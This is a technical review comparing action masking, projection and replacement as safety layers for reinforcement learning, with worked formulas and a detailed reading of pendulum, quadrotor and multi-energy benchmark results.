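# Action masking, projection and replacement compared: benchmarks of safety layers for reinforcement learning

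## Three ways to correct an unsafe action, and what they are compared with

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the controller observes the state of a system (such as the angle and speed of a pendulum), picks an action (a torque at the pivot) and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, now usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the network to maximize the policy's total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ just under 1 per time step. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process.

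An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and a trained one can still misbehave in states it never met in training. On a drone or in a power grid this may do serious harm, so engineers put a safety layer between the policy and the system. This layer lets through only actions that a verifier has checked. Control engineers tend to call it a safety filter, and researchers in formal verification call it a shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the designs by what happens to an unsafe action. Action replacement discards it and uses a safe one instead. Action projection moves it to the closest safe action. Action masking restricts the policy beforehand so that it cannot pick an unsafe action. The paper's literature search found 620 papers, 47 of which gave hard safety guarantees during both training and operation.

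### The check that all three share

A safety layer checks actions with a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the verifier can prove action $a$ safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The actions that pass in a given state form the verified safe action set, $\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a \mid \varphi(s,a)=1\}$. The check may reject a safe action because the proof is too coarse, but it never accepts an unsafe one, so the verified set is usually smaller than the set of actions that are actually safe.

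The safety function accepts an action only if every state that could follow meets the safety specification and has at least one verified action. The second condition is needed because a state can meet the specification even when an accident is unavoidable. For example, a car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

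The guarantee then follows by induction. If the system starts in a state that has a verified action and takes that action, then by the definition just given, every possible next state meets the specification and, unless the episode ends there, has a verified action too. Repeating this step shows that every later state in the episode meets the specification. The argument makes no assumption about the policy, which may be a random network at the start of training.

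To predict which states could follow an action, the verifier needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, including the effects of measurement error, wind and an imprecisely known payload. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. It can be much simpler than the real system, which makes checking faster, as long as its predictions always include the real behaviour. Where no such model exists, they write, provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the control literature, reject the complaint that these methods pursue an impossible absolute safety, because a guarantee covers only a given class of failure under given operating conditions. Designers often weaken the specification as well. Since no manoeuvre can rule out another driver hitting a parked car, work on driving usually aims to prove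 only that the vehicle itself never causes a collision.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Action replacement has the simplest formula. If the policy proposes $a$, the system receives

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the replacement function $\psi$ must return a verified action. It can draw one at random from the verified set, or it can call a fail-safe controller, a simple controller that someone designed in advance to bring the system to safety (for the car: brake). *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a common shortcut for the random version, which is to keep sampling from the whole action space until some action passes the check. One of the earliest shields, from 2018, had the policy output a ranked list of actions and executed the highest-ranked one that passed.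 In every variant the layer needs to find just one verified action, and that makes replacement the easiest of the three to build.

Action projection keeps as much of the policy's intention as it can. It solves an optimisation problem,

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat{a})=1,$$

in which "dist" is some measure of distance, typically the ordinary Euclidean one. This presupposes that distance between actions means something. For torques it does; for a menu of "buy", "sell" and "wait" it may not.

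Action masking works before the choice instead of after it. With a finite list of actions, the layer checks each one, sets the probability of the failures to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four equally likely actions, where masking one raises the probability of each of the others from 0.25 to 0.33. The programmer replaces the network's raw score for the masked action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before converting the scores to probabilities. Huang and Ontañón also prove that the usual learning rule, which shifts the network towards actions that earned more reward, remains mathematically valid with masking, and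 that the masked action's score receives no update.

A continuous action has no list to go through. Krasowski and colleagues, who found no existing method for this case, proposed to shrink the whole action space onto the verified set. If an action can range from $l$ to $u$, and the verified actions range from $l_\varphi$ to $u_\varphi$, the system receives

$$\tilde{a} = l_\varphi + \frac{a - l}{u - l}\,(u_\varphi - l_\varphi).$$

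An action with several components gets this treatment in each component separately.

Their version requires both sets to be boxes with the same centre, while later methods handle general convex sets. Masking requires more from the verifier than the other two methods because it needs all or a large part of the verified set. A policy that can choose among only one or two verified actions has nothing to explore.

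In a one-dimensional example, actions range over $[-1, 1]$ and the verified safe set in the current state is $[-0.4, 0.4]$. Rescaling a proposed action of 0.9 gives $(0.9+1)\times 0.8/2 - 0.4 = 0.36$.

| Method | Proposed 0.9 (unsafe) | Proposed 0.2 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, fail-safe controller | 0, for example | 0.2 |
| Replacement, random sampling | any value from −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
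| Projection | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Replacement and projection leave the safe proposal alone. Masking changes it, because rescaling moves every action except the one at the centre.

The methods also affect exploration differently. If an untrained policy picks uniformly from $[-1,1]$, 60% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection then moves 30% of all actions to exactly 0.4 and another 30% to exactly −0.4, while the fail-safe controller replaces all the unsafe proposals with 0. Random sampling and masking both spread the executed actions evenly over the safe set, but they differ once the policy has learned a preference. If it now proposes only values between 0.5 and 1, random sampling still draws actions from all of $[-0.4, 0.4]$ and loses the preference, whereas masking maps the proposals to values between 0.2 and 0.4. Projection executes 0.4 every time. *Safe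 Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the resulting problem action aliasing. Many different proposals earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward which of them was nearest to being safe.

When the safety layer changes an action, the learning algorithm can record either the proposed action or the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues expect recording the proposed action to suit on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what their current policy does, and recording the executed action to suit off-policy algorithms, which can also learn from the actions of other policies. A third option is to record the proposed action but subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy learns to avoid corrections. The algorithm can also store two records for each correction, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed action.

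### Where the safety function comes from

Most safety functions for physical systems are based on invariant sets. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some action keeps the system inside. It is robust control invariant if this holds for every disturbance within assumed bounds. One example is the set of all states in which the car's distance to the wall is at least its braking distance, since hard braking always keeps the car in that set. The safety function then only has to check whether every state an action could lead to is inside the set. Finding some invariant set is easy, as Hsu and colleagues point out, since a robot that never moves stays in one, but finding a large one is hard. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard numerical method for finding the largest possible set, computes a value for each point on a grid of states. The computation grows exponentially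 with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about six in practice.

A control barrier function describes a set of this kind by a formula. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside, and for which some available action always satisfies

$$\dot{h}(s,a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

Here $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The value of $h$ may fall quickly well inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. For the car, let $h$ be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, and let $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. At 20 metres per second and 60 metres from the wall, $h$ is 20, and the condition requires braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared, half of what the brakes can do. If the policy chooses to coast, the closest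 action that meets the condition is to brake at exactly that rate. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, earlier versions of the idea required that $h$ never fall anywhere, which is stricter than safety needs, since this car would have had to brake at full strength however far away the wall was. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the projection becomes a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control. Finding $h$ is harder. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, know of no universal method, only constructions for particular classes of systems, and limits on the strength of the actuators complicate those.

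Predictive safety filters plan ahead instead of using an explicit description of the safe set. At every step, the filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a sequence of $N$ actions that respects all constraints and ends in a terminal set, a small set of states already known to be safe (for the car, standing still). It chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal, so a proposal that can start a valid plan goes through unchanged. If the search finds no new plan, the filter follows the rest of the last one, and when that runs out a local controller takes over inside the terminal set. The full method learns its model from data and guarantees safety at a chosen probability, tightening the constraints as the forecast grows less certain. Predictive filters depend on the model as much as any other method does.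 Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the assumptions can make such a filter fail, and they add a softened version of the planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back.

### Methods that only train for safety

Safety layers are compared with methods that change the training, leave the policy's actions alone and need no model of the system. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that a method only encourages the policy to satisfy. Most of the comparison methods belong to the last level and are called heuristic safe reinforcement learning here.

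The oldest method is a penalty, a fixed amount that the designer subtracts from the reward whenever the policy does something unwanted. The designer has to guess its size, and the results depend on that guess. Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masking in a small strategy game in which an agent harvests resources and most possible commands are invalid. With the mask, the agent reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. With a penalty of 0.01 per invalid command, it also reached 40 on the smallest map, but with a penalty of 1 it scored 0 there, presumably because doing nothing was the surest way to avoid the penalty. On the three larger maps, no agent trained with a penalty got above 1. Invalid commands in the game do no damage, so these results are evidence about learning speed, not safety. When the mask was removed after training, the return of the agents trained with it dropped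 to 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest.

A constrained Markov decision process replaces the guessed penalty with a budget. Each step has a cost next to its reward, and the problem is to find

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ the expected total cost and $d$ the limit. Everything hangs on the word "expected". With a budget of 25, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth satisfies the constraint.

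Lagrangian methods solve this problem by learning the penalty. They subtract the cost, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$, from the reward, and after each round of training they update the factor:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr),$$

with $\hat{J}_C$ the measured cost and $\eta$ a step size. As *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the price of a violation rises while the policy overspends and falls or stays put while it keeps within the limit. The price lags behind the behaviour, however. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that cost and multiplier oscillate throughout training, and proposes to damp them with a richer update rule borrowed from control engineering. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions its readers that a policy may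 violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

Trust-region methods take small steps instead. In Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, every update looks for the policy with the most reward among those that stay close to the current one and whose estimated cost stays within the budget. Closeness here means an average statistical distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of at most $\delta$. They proved a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

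$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. This is a real guarantee, and a loose one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so even an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 leaves room for an overshoot of 14. The working algorithm also replaces reward and cost with local approximations. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a newer method, sorts the current competitors into four types: Lagrangian methods, a variant with an extra penalty term, pure penalty methods, and trust-region methods such as CPO.

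### What the benchmarks measure

Comparisons between these methods may report reward, intervention rate and computing time. Reward is normally compared with that of a policy trained without protection. A safety layer does not always lower reward, since keeping exploration away from hopeless states can also speed up learning. The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the safety layer changed the policy's action, and it indicates how much of the good behaviour comes from the policy itself. This rate means little for masking by rescaling, which changes nearly every action. Computing time matters because a controller that runs 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds to evaluate the policy, check the action and correct it.

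Benchmarks need to count violations separately during training and for the finished policy, because heuristic methods tend to commit most of their violations early in training. For a safety layer, both counts should be zero by construction as long as its model is valid, so even one violation points to an error in the model or the code.

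## The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark that tested all three methods

Separate papers on masking, projection and replacement can hardly settle which one reduces reward the least, because each uses its own task and verifier. Krasowski and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich were the first to run all three on the same tasks with the same verifier. They released a preprint in 2022 and a much extended journal version in 2023. They found that replacement did best on average, but the ranking changes a good deal with the learning algorithm, and one table is inconsistent with the text.

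### Two balancing tasks and one check

The first task is an inverted pendulum, a rod one metre long with a mass of one kilogram, which a motor has to hold upright. If $\theta$ is the angle from the upright position and $a$ the motor's action, the equation of motion is

$$\ddot{\theta} = 9.81 \sin\theta + a, \qquad -30 \le a \le 30.$$

Gravity contributes at most 9.81 and the motor up to 30, so the motor can overcome gravity at any angle. For algorithms that need a finite set of actions, the researchers used 21 equally spaced values from the action range.

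The second task is to make a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, hover at a fixed point while moving only in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are two position coordinates, the roll angle, and the rate of change of each. The policy controls the thrust and the roll. A disturbance with two components, each between −0.1 and 0.1, acts on the drone throughout.

For each task, the researchers computed one invariant set around the goal, and every safety layer checks actions against it. Without a shared check, a method could look better because its verifier accepted more actions.

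The benchmark compared four safety layers: sampled replacement (which substitutes a random verified action), fail-safe replacement, projection and masking. In the first preprint, the fail-safe controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback controller that corrects in proportion to the deviation from the goal.

The researchers trained five algorithm variants with each safety layer. Two were versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. The other three were the off-policy algorithms DQN, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC). The deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value for each action on a list and picks the highest. TD3 and SAC handle continuous actions by learning a value function and a policy that chooses actions with high values. Including the unprotected baselines and the different ways of recording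 corrections, each variant had twelve configurations, for a total of sixty per task. Each configuration trained with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

An algorithm learns from records of the form (state, action, next state, reward). Suppose the policy proposes an action of 20, the safety layer executes 12 instead, and the reward for the step is −0.3. The benchmark compared four ways to store this step.

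| Name in the benchmark | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 20 | −0.3 |
| Adaption penalty | 20 | a much lower, penalised value |
| Safe action | 12 | −0.3 |
| Both | 20, and in a second record 12 | penalised for 20, −0.3 for 12 |

In the first preprint's pendulum experiments, the penalty was −30. The reward curves and tables exclude it so that penalised agents don't look worse than they are.

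The naive record looks wrong, since the system never received the 20. It is consistent all the same. Seen from the policy, the layer is part of the world, and in that world proposing 20 has the effect of whatever the layer puts in its place. For replacement, Krasowski and colleagues write this as a changed transition probability. A verified action leads to the next state $s'$ with the usual probability $T(s,a,s')$. Every unsafe proposal leads there with the same average probability,

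$$\sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)\,T(s,\tilde a,s'),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the rule that draws the replacement $\tilde a$ from the verified safe set. The rewards change in the same way. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn in it.

Some safety layers can't use all four records. A fail-safe controller produces continuous actions, which may be missing from a discrete agent's list, so the researchers used only the naive and penalised records with it. For masking they used only the naive record. Recording the rescaled action would be inconsistent, because the layer would rescale it again the next time. In the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the mask turned a proposal of 0.9 into 0.36. If the policy learns that 0.36 is good and proposes it in the same state, the system receives 0.144.

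### Why the executed action misleads PPO

Storing the executed action was the one choice in the benchmark that clearly did damage, and it did so only with PPO. The explanation in the paper is brief: PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, and the corrected action doesn't. The mechanism is easiest to see in PPO's learning rule. After collecting a batch of steps with the old policy, PPO looks for a new policy that increases

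$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right],$$

where $\hat A$, the advantage, estimates how much better action $a$ turned out than the policy's average in that state. The ratio corrects for the fact that the new policy would choose $a$ more or less often than the old one did. This correction is only right if the old policy really drew $a$ at random from its own distribution.

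Suppose the verified set is $[-0.4, 0.4]$ and the policy samples actions from a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. Projection executes 0.4, which is five standard deviations below the mean, where the probability density is about 270,000 times lower than at the mean. The record therefore lists 0.4 as the policy's action, although the policy would almost never sample a value that low.

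PPO ignores any further gain from a record once the ratio has moved by more than a set margin, which was 0.1 on the quadrotor. For an action this far from the mean, the ratio reaches 1.1 when the mean has moved only 0.002 towards the action, so even a good result barely pulls the policy towards safety. For an action one standard deviation from the mean, PPO would allow a shift five times as large. If the corrected action turns out worse than average, the update pushes the mean away from 0.4, further into the unsafe region. The unsafe proposal itself isn't recorded, so it can't push the mean back.

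The results fit this account. When the record contained the executed action, continuous PPO behind a projection layer scored −1.14 on the pendulum, and the layer still corrected 76% of its actions after training. With any of the other three records, it scored −0.06 or −0.07 and needed no corrections. On the quadrotor, PPO agents trained on executed actions still needed correction in 68% to 86% of steps.

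Off-policy algorithms such as TD3, SAC and DQN don't have this problem. They learn the value of taking an action in a state, so they can learn from the executed action even if the safety layer chose it. With these algorithms, recording the executed action improved projection's average deployment reward on the quadrotor from −0.18 to −0.15 and made no real difference to sampled replacement.

### What came out on average

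No agent with a safety layer violated the constraints on either task, during or after training. The simulated systems behaved exactly as the verifier's model assumed, so this result doesn't show whether a drone would stay within the constraints in a gust stronger than the assumed bounds.

The pendulum results barely differ between methods. After training, every configuration except the two PPO agents that learned from projected actions scored between −0.06 and −0.15, where values closer to zero are better, with a spread of about 0.07 between episodes. The unprotected PPO, TD3 and DQN agents scored between −0.06 and −0.08 and also committed no violations in these final runs, although in the first preprint they had often violated the constraints early in training. The motor was three times as strong as gravity, so the task was probably too easy to reveal differences in quality between the safety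 layers.

The quadrotor is the more informative task. With the naive record, the final rewards in the deployment table, averaged over the five algorithms, are −0.18 for sampled replacement, −0.23 for fail-safe replacement and −0.24 for projection. With an intervention penalty, they improve to −0.16, −0.19 and −0.21. These averages agree with the paper's two main findings, that replacement did best and that a penalty helps. However, of the fifteen pairings of an algorithm with one of these three layers, the penalty improved ten, made four worse and left one unchanged.

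The penalty reduced corrections most for discrete PPO. The share of corrected steps fell from 46% to 2% with a projection layer and from 41% to 1% with a fail-safe controller. Penalizing each correction teaches the agent to propose actions that need none, instead of relying on the safety layer indefinitely. Krasowski and colleagues warn that on other tasks, a badly chosen penalty could teach the agent to avoid corrections at the expense of the task itself.

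### The ranking depends on the algorithm

Averaging over five algorithms obscures most of what happened on the quadrotor. Each cell in the table below gives the mean reward with the naive record, then with an intervention penalty. Masking has only one version.

| Algorithm | Sampled replacement | Fail-safe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 / −0.21 | −0.26 / −0.20 | −0.25 / −0.22 | −0.16 |
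| PPO, continuous | −0.39 / −0.28 | −0.27 / −0.31 | −0.31 / −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 / −0.11 | −0.34 / −0.19 | −0.34 / −0.24 | −0.25 |
| DQN | −0.05 / −0.06 | −0.07 / −0.06 | −0.09 / −0.05 | −0.15 |

Masking is the best layer for TD3 and the worst for continuous PPO, although it rescales the drone's actions in the same way for both. Fail-safe replacement with the naive record ranks first for continuous PPO and last for TD3. With SAC, sampled replacement scored −0.15, projection −0.20 and the fail-safe controller −0.21. A researcher's recommendation on masking would therefore have depended on whether they tested only TD3 or only continuous PPO.

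Many of these gaps are also small relative to the noise. Continuous PPO scored −0.27 with the fail-safe controller and −0.31 with projection, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both cases. DQN with masking averaged −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some runs were fine and others poor. The TD3 and SAC results vary much less, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.05 in most configurations, and there sampled replacement's lead over projection looks real.

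Projection's weakness is that it intervenes often. With SAC, it corrected about half of all steps, whichever record the agent learned from, while sampled replacement corrected only 5%. Krasowski and colleagues observed a reason for this. Projection executes an action on the border of the verified safe set, which often leaves the system in a state where fewer actions pass the check. After a few unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any are left. A random verified action tends to lie further inside the set. Projection also suffers from action aliasing, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* later analysed in detail.

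The intervention rates of masking don't belong in this comparison, because for masking the researchers defined the rate differently, as

$$1 - \frac{|\mathbb{A}_\varphi(s)|}{|\mathbb{A}|},$$

the share of the action space that the mask blocks. A rate of 0.57 for masking with continuous PPO means that the mask removed 57% of the possible actions on average. It doesn't say how many of the policy's choices would have failed the check, and one can't hold it against projection's 0.47.

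### Unprotected agents, and a row that doesn't fit

Three of the five unprotected agents failed on the quadrotor. TD3 scored −0.90, SAC −0.88 and continuous PPO −0.86, with violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. Every protected configuration scored −0.44 or better. Unprotected discrete PPO scored −0.11 with no violations. The best protected version of discrete PPO only matched that score, and the others scored lower.

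The TD3 row is odd. Krasowski and colleagues write of the training curves that the unprotected TD3 agent converged fastest of all, but that agent ends at −0.90 and spends nearly all its time outside the safe region, so it hasn't converged to anything useful.

The mismatch most likely arose because the journal version shows new training curves next to deployment results from an earlier preprint, with only the SAC rows added. The preprint's quadrotor agents trained for 100,000 steps with five seeds, and its table gives means over 15 test episodes. The journal version doubled these numbers to 200,000 steps, ten seeds and 30 episodes. Yet the PPO and TD3 results on the pendulum, and their rewards, standard deviations and intervention rates on the quadrotor, are the same in both tables to the last printed digit. New training runs would not reproduce dozens of averages exactly.

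If so, the table describes agents that had trained half as long as the text implies, and unprotected TD3 may fail on this task only with the shorter training. The comparisons between safety layers would still involve agents trained alike, but they rest on five seeds instead of ten. The journal version also has a smaller mismatch between its text and tables, since the printed reward formula gives positive values while every reward in the tables is negative.

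### Why protection raised the reward

The safety layers mostly improved performance, although people usually expect them to reduce it. Both tasks reward the agent for being close to a goal state, and the safe region is drawn around that same goal. Any layer that keeps the system inside the region therefore also keeps it fairly near the goal, whatever the policy does.

The four PPO configurations that learned from executed actions and needed correction in most steps scored between −0.42 and −0.44, with almost no variation between runs. This seems to be roughly the reward the safety layer earns by keeping the drone inside the region while the policy contributes almost nothing. If so, masking with continuous PPO (−0.43) had learned very little, and the gap between an unprotected agent at −0.9 and a protected one at −0.4 comes mostly from keeping the drone inside the region.

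Narrower exploration may also have helped. Krasowski and colleagues report that protected agents performed better early in training and converged about as fast as unprotected agents or faster. They add that an unprotected agent may sometimes learn more about the system because it observes the effects of unsafe actions.

On many other tasks, safety and reward conflict. The paper gives the example of a car that arrives sooner if it drives faster but then has less room to avoid a collision. A verifier that rejects too many actions would keep such a car from moving. Neither benchmark task has this conflict, so the results don't show which of the three methods gives up the least reward when the best behaviour lies near the edge of what is safe. Projection might do better there, since it keeps the action as close as possible to the one the policy chose.

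The benchmark has other limits. Six state variables is few for a robot, and the only specification is to stay inside a fixed region, with no moving obstacles or traffic rules. The continuous mask handles only boxes, and Krasowski and colleagues call its results on the quadrotor mixed. Continuous masking was also new at the time, whereas projection and replacement had been developed for years. Masking's poor results with continuous PPO are therefore evidence about this mask more than about masking in general.

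### How the advice changed

The first preprint covered only the pendulum. The researchers saw no significant differences between the final rewards of the three methods when each used its best learning record, and wrote that the best choice depends on the task. They expected that a harder task might show differences, but doubted that it would be easy to find one on which all three could run under comparable conditions. They later used the quadrotor as that task and changed their conclusion to a ranking with replacement first.

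Their final advice follows from the ranking and from the trouble they had in building each layer:

- If the verified safe actions are easy to list, as with a short menu of discrete actions, sampled replacement and masking are both simple to build, and no fail-safe controller is needed. When finding safe actions takes too long, a fail-safe controller is the only practical option.
- They would not recommend projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the layer needed a backup anyway, either the solution from an earlier step or a fail-safe controller. They make an exception for engineers who already have a control barrier function or a predictive controller for their system.
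- For continuous actions they would hold back on masking until someone finds a general and efficient method for sets that are not boxes.
- The learning record should include an intervention penalty where possible. The executed action belongs in the record only with off-policy algorithms.

The advice on learning records has the strongest support because the damage to PPO appeared on both tasks, with continuous and discrete actions, and has a clear cause. The preference for replacement over projection is based on one drone model, differences of a few hundredths, and a plausible practical complaint about infeasible optimization problems. The support for a penalty is somewhere in between. Krasowski and colleagues write that more substantial claims about the most promising approach need further research.

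### A second comparison, on an energy system

Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022) also compared replacement with projection in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*. They simulated a site that has to meet its demand for heat and electricity using a wind turbine, solar panels, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power plant, a battery and a heat store. Every 15 simulated minutes, a TD3 agent sets the power of the five controllable units to keep energy costs low as electricity prices change. The constraint is that heat production must match demand to within 15%.

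They tested three safety layers. The first, called SafeFallback, is fail-safe replacement. If an action fails the check, a simple rule replaces it by running the combined heat and power plant as far as demand allows and covering the rest with the boiler. The agent stores both the proposed action with a penalty and the executed action with its reward.

GiveSafe, the second, needs no fallback rule. It rejects an unsafe action, stores it with a penalty, and samples the policy again until an action passes. Unlike the sampled replacement in the Munich benchmark, this keeps the policy's learned preferences, but it may take many attempts if the policy strongly favors unsafe actions.

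Projection was the third. It used OptLayer, a method that other researchers had published in 2018.

The table gives each agent's score as a percentage of the unprotected agent's score after training, and the mismatch between heat production and demand. All values are averages of five runs of 15 simulated years each.

| Layer | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
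|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| Fail-safe replacement | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| Repeated sampling | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

With the fallback rule, the agent scored 94.6% before any training, mostly because the check rejected nearly everything the random agent proposed and the rule ran the site instead. The unprotected agent needed almost two and a half simulated years to reach that score. Projection started lowest of the three safety layers, but overtook repeated sampling after about six months and fail-safe replacement after about ten, and finished first. The abstract gives the starting scores of all three layers and the final result of SafeFallback, but doesn't mention that projection finished ahead of SafeFallback.

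A lead of 1.1 percentage points over five runs, with no reported spread, is weak evidence for projection. The test conditions also differed between methods, mostly to projection's disadvantage. Its solver needs simple formulas, so Ceusters and colleagues gave it linear approximations of the heat pump and the heat store, while the other two layers used more accurate models learned from data. This is why projection's first actions slightly overshot the 15% limit. When they gave the fail-safe layer the same linear formulas, its starting score also fell slightly, from −5.331 to −5.431 on the original scale, and its heat mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. Projection also used the fail-safe agent's learning settings, while the unprotected agent and the repeated-sampling agent each had their own.

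Ceusters and colleagues recommend the fail-safe version, although it came second, because a simple rule that satisfies the constraints is usually available and the layer doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The time saved on their laptop was minor for trained agents, which took 0.058 seconds per simulated step with the fail-safe version and 0.069 with projection. With an untrained agent, a single projection step could take more than six seconds, but that is still negligible when decisions are 15 minutes apart.

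Ceusters and colleagues describe their methods as giving hard guarantees, but their set-up does not fully support this claim. The check relies on models fitted to historical data, with average errors between 0.3% and 1.4% of each unit's range, whereas the guarantee in the previous section requires a bound on the worst-case error. In the simulation, the 15% tolerance was wide enough to cover the errors. They suggest making the check stricter than the real limit when the model is poor.

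In both the energy study and the Munich benchmark, safety layers could raise the final reward, and they improved starting scores a lot. The order of the layers differed, though. With TD3, the algorithm both studies used, projection finished first in the energy study but behind sampled replacement on the Munich quadrotor. The studies also differed in their versions of sampling, their learning records and their tasks, so the different order can't be traced to a single cause.

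In practice, a safety layer may be able to combine methods that the two rankings treat as alternatives. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) describes a test of a later layer by Ceusters and others, on a home with a battery and an electric-car charger. This layer projects an unsafe action to the nearest safe one if the distance between them is within a set threshold. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback rule in which the battery serves the household's own consumption. It then runs the projection again to find how fast the car may charge, because charging at full power could still trip the main circuit breaker.

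## Projection placed in the environment or inside the policy

In the Munich benchmark, the projection layer still corrected about half of SAC's actions after training. That benchmark always placed the projection in the simulated environment, where the learning algorithm can only discover its effects by trial and error. The projection can instead be the last layer of the policy network, so that training takes it into account directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, by Hannah Markgraf and colleagues, compares the two arrangements in theory and in experiments. Kasaura and colleagues had already compared some projection variants on robotics tasks in 2023, but only with fixed constraints and deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

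Both arrangements execute the same projected action and give the same safety guarantee, so only the learning differs. The value function that algorithms such as TD3 learn alongside the policy is called the critic, $q(s,a)$, and each update shifts the policy's action in the direction in which the critic rises. Let $P(a)$ be the projected action and $\theta$ the policy's parameters. The update directions are

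$$\text{hidden: } \nabla_\theta \pi(s)\,\nabla_a q(s,a), \qquad \text{built in: } \nabla_\theta \pi(s)\,\nabla_a P(a)\,\nabla_{\tilde a} q(s,\tilde a) \ \text{ with } \tilde a = P(a).$$

The critic learns the value of proposed actions when the projection is hidden in the environment, and the value of executed actions when the projection is built into the policy. In the second case, the extra factor $\nabla_a P(a)$ converts the critic's gradient with respect to the executed action into a gradient with respect to the proposal. This factor is the Jacobian of the projection, a matrix of how much each component of the executed action changes when a component of the proposal changes.

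### When projection preserves the optimum

Projection can reduce reward if training ignores it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyses this case for Q-learning, which learns only a critic and picks the action with the highest value. Suppose an action has two components and the value $-(a_1-1)^2 - 9(a_2-1)^2$, and the verified safe set contains all actions with $a_1 + a_2 \le 1$. The best action overall is $(1,1)$, which is unsafe. Projection minimises only distance, so it replaces this action with the closest safe one, $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a value of −2.5. But $(0.1, 0.9)$ is also safe and has a value of −0.9, because an error in the second component lowers the value nine times as much as an equal error in the first.

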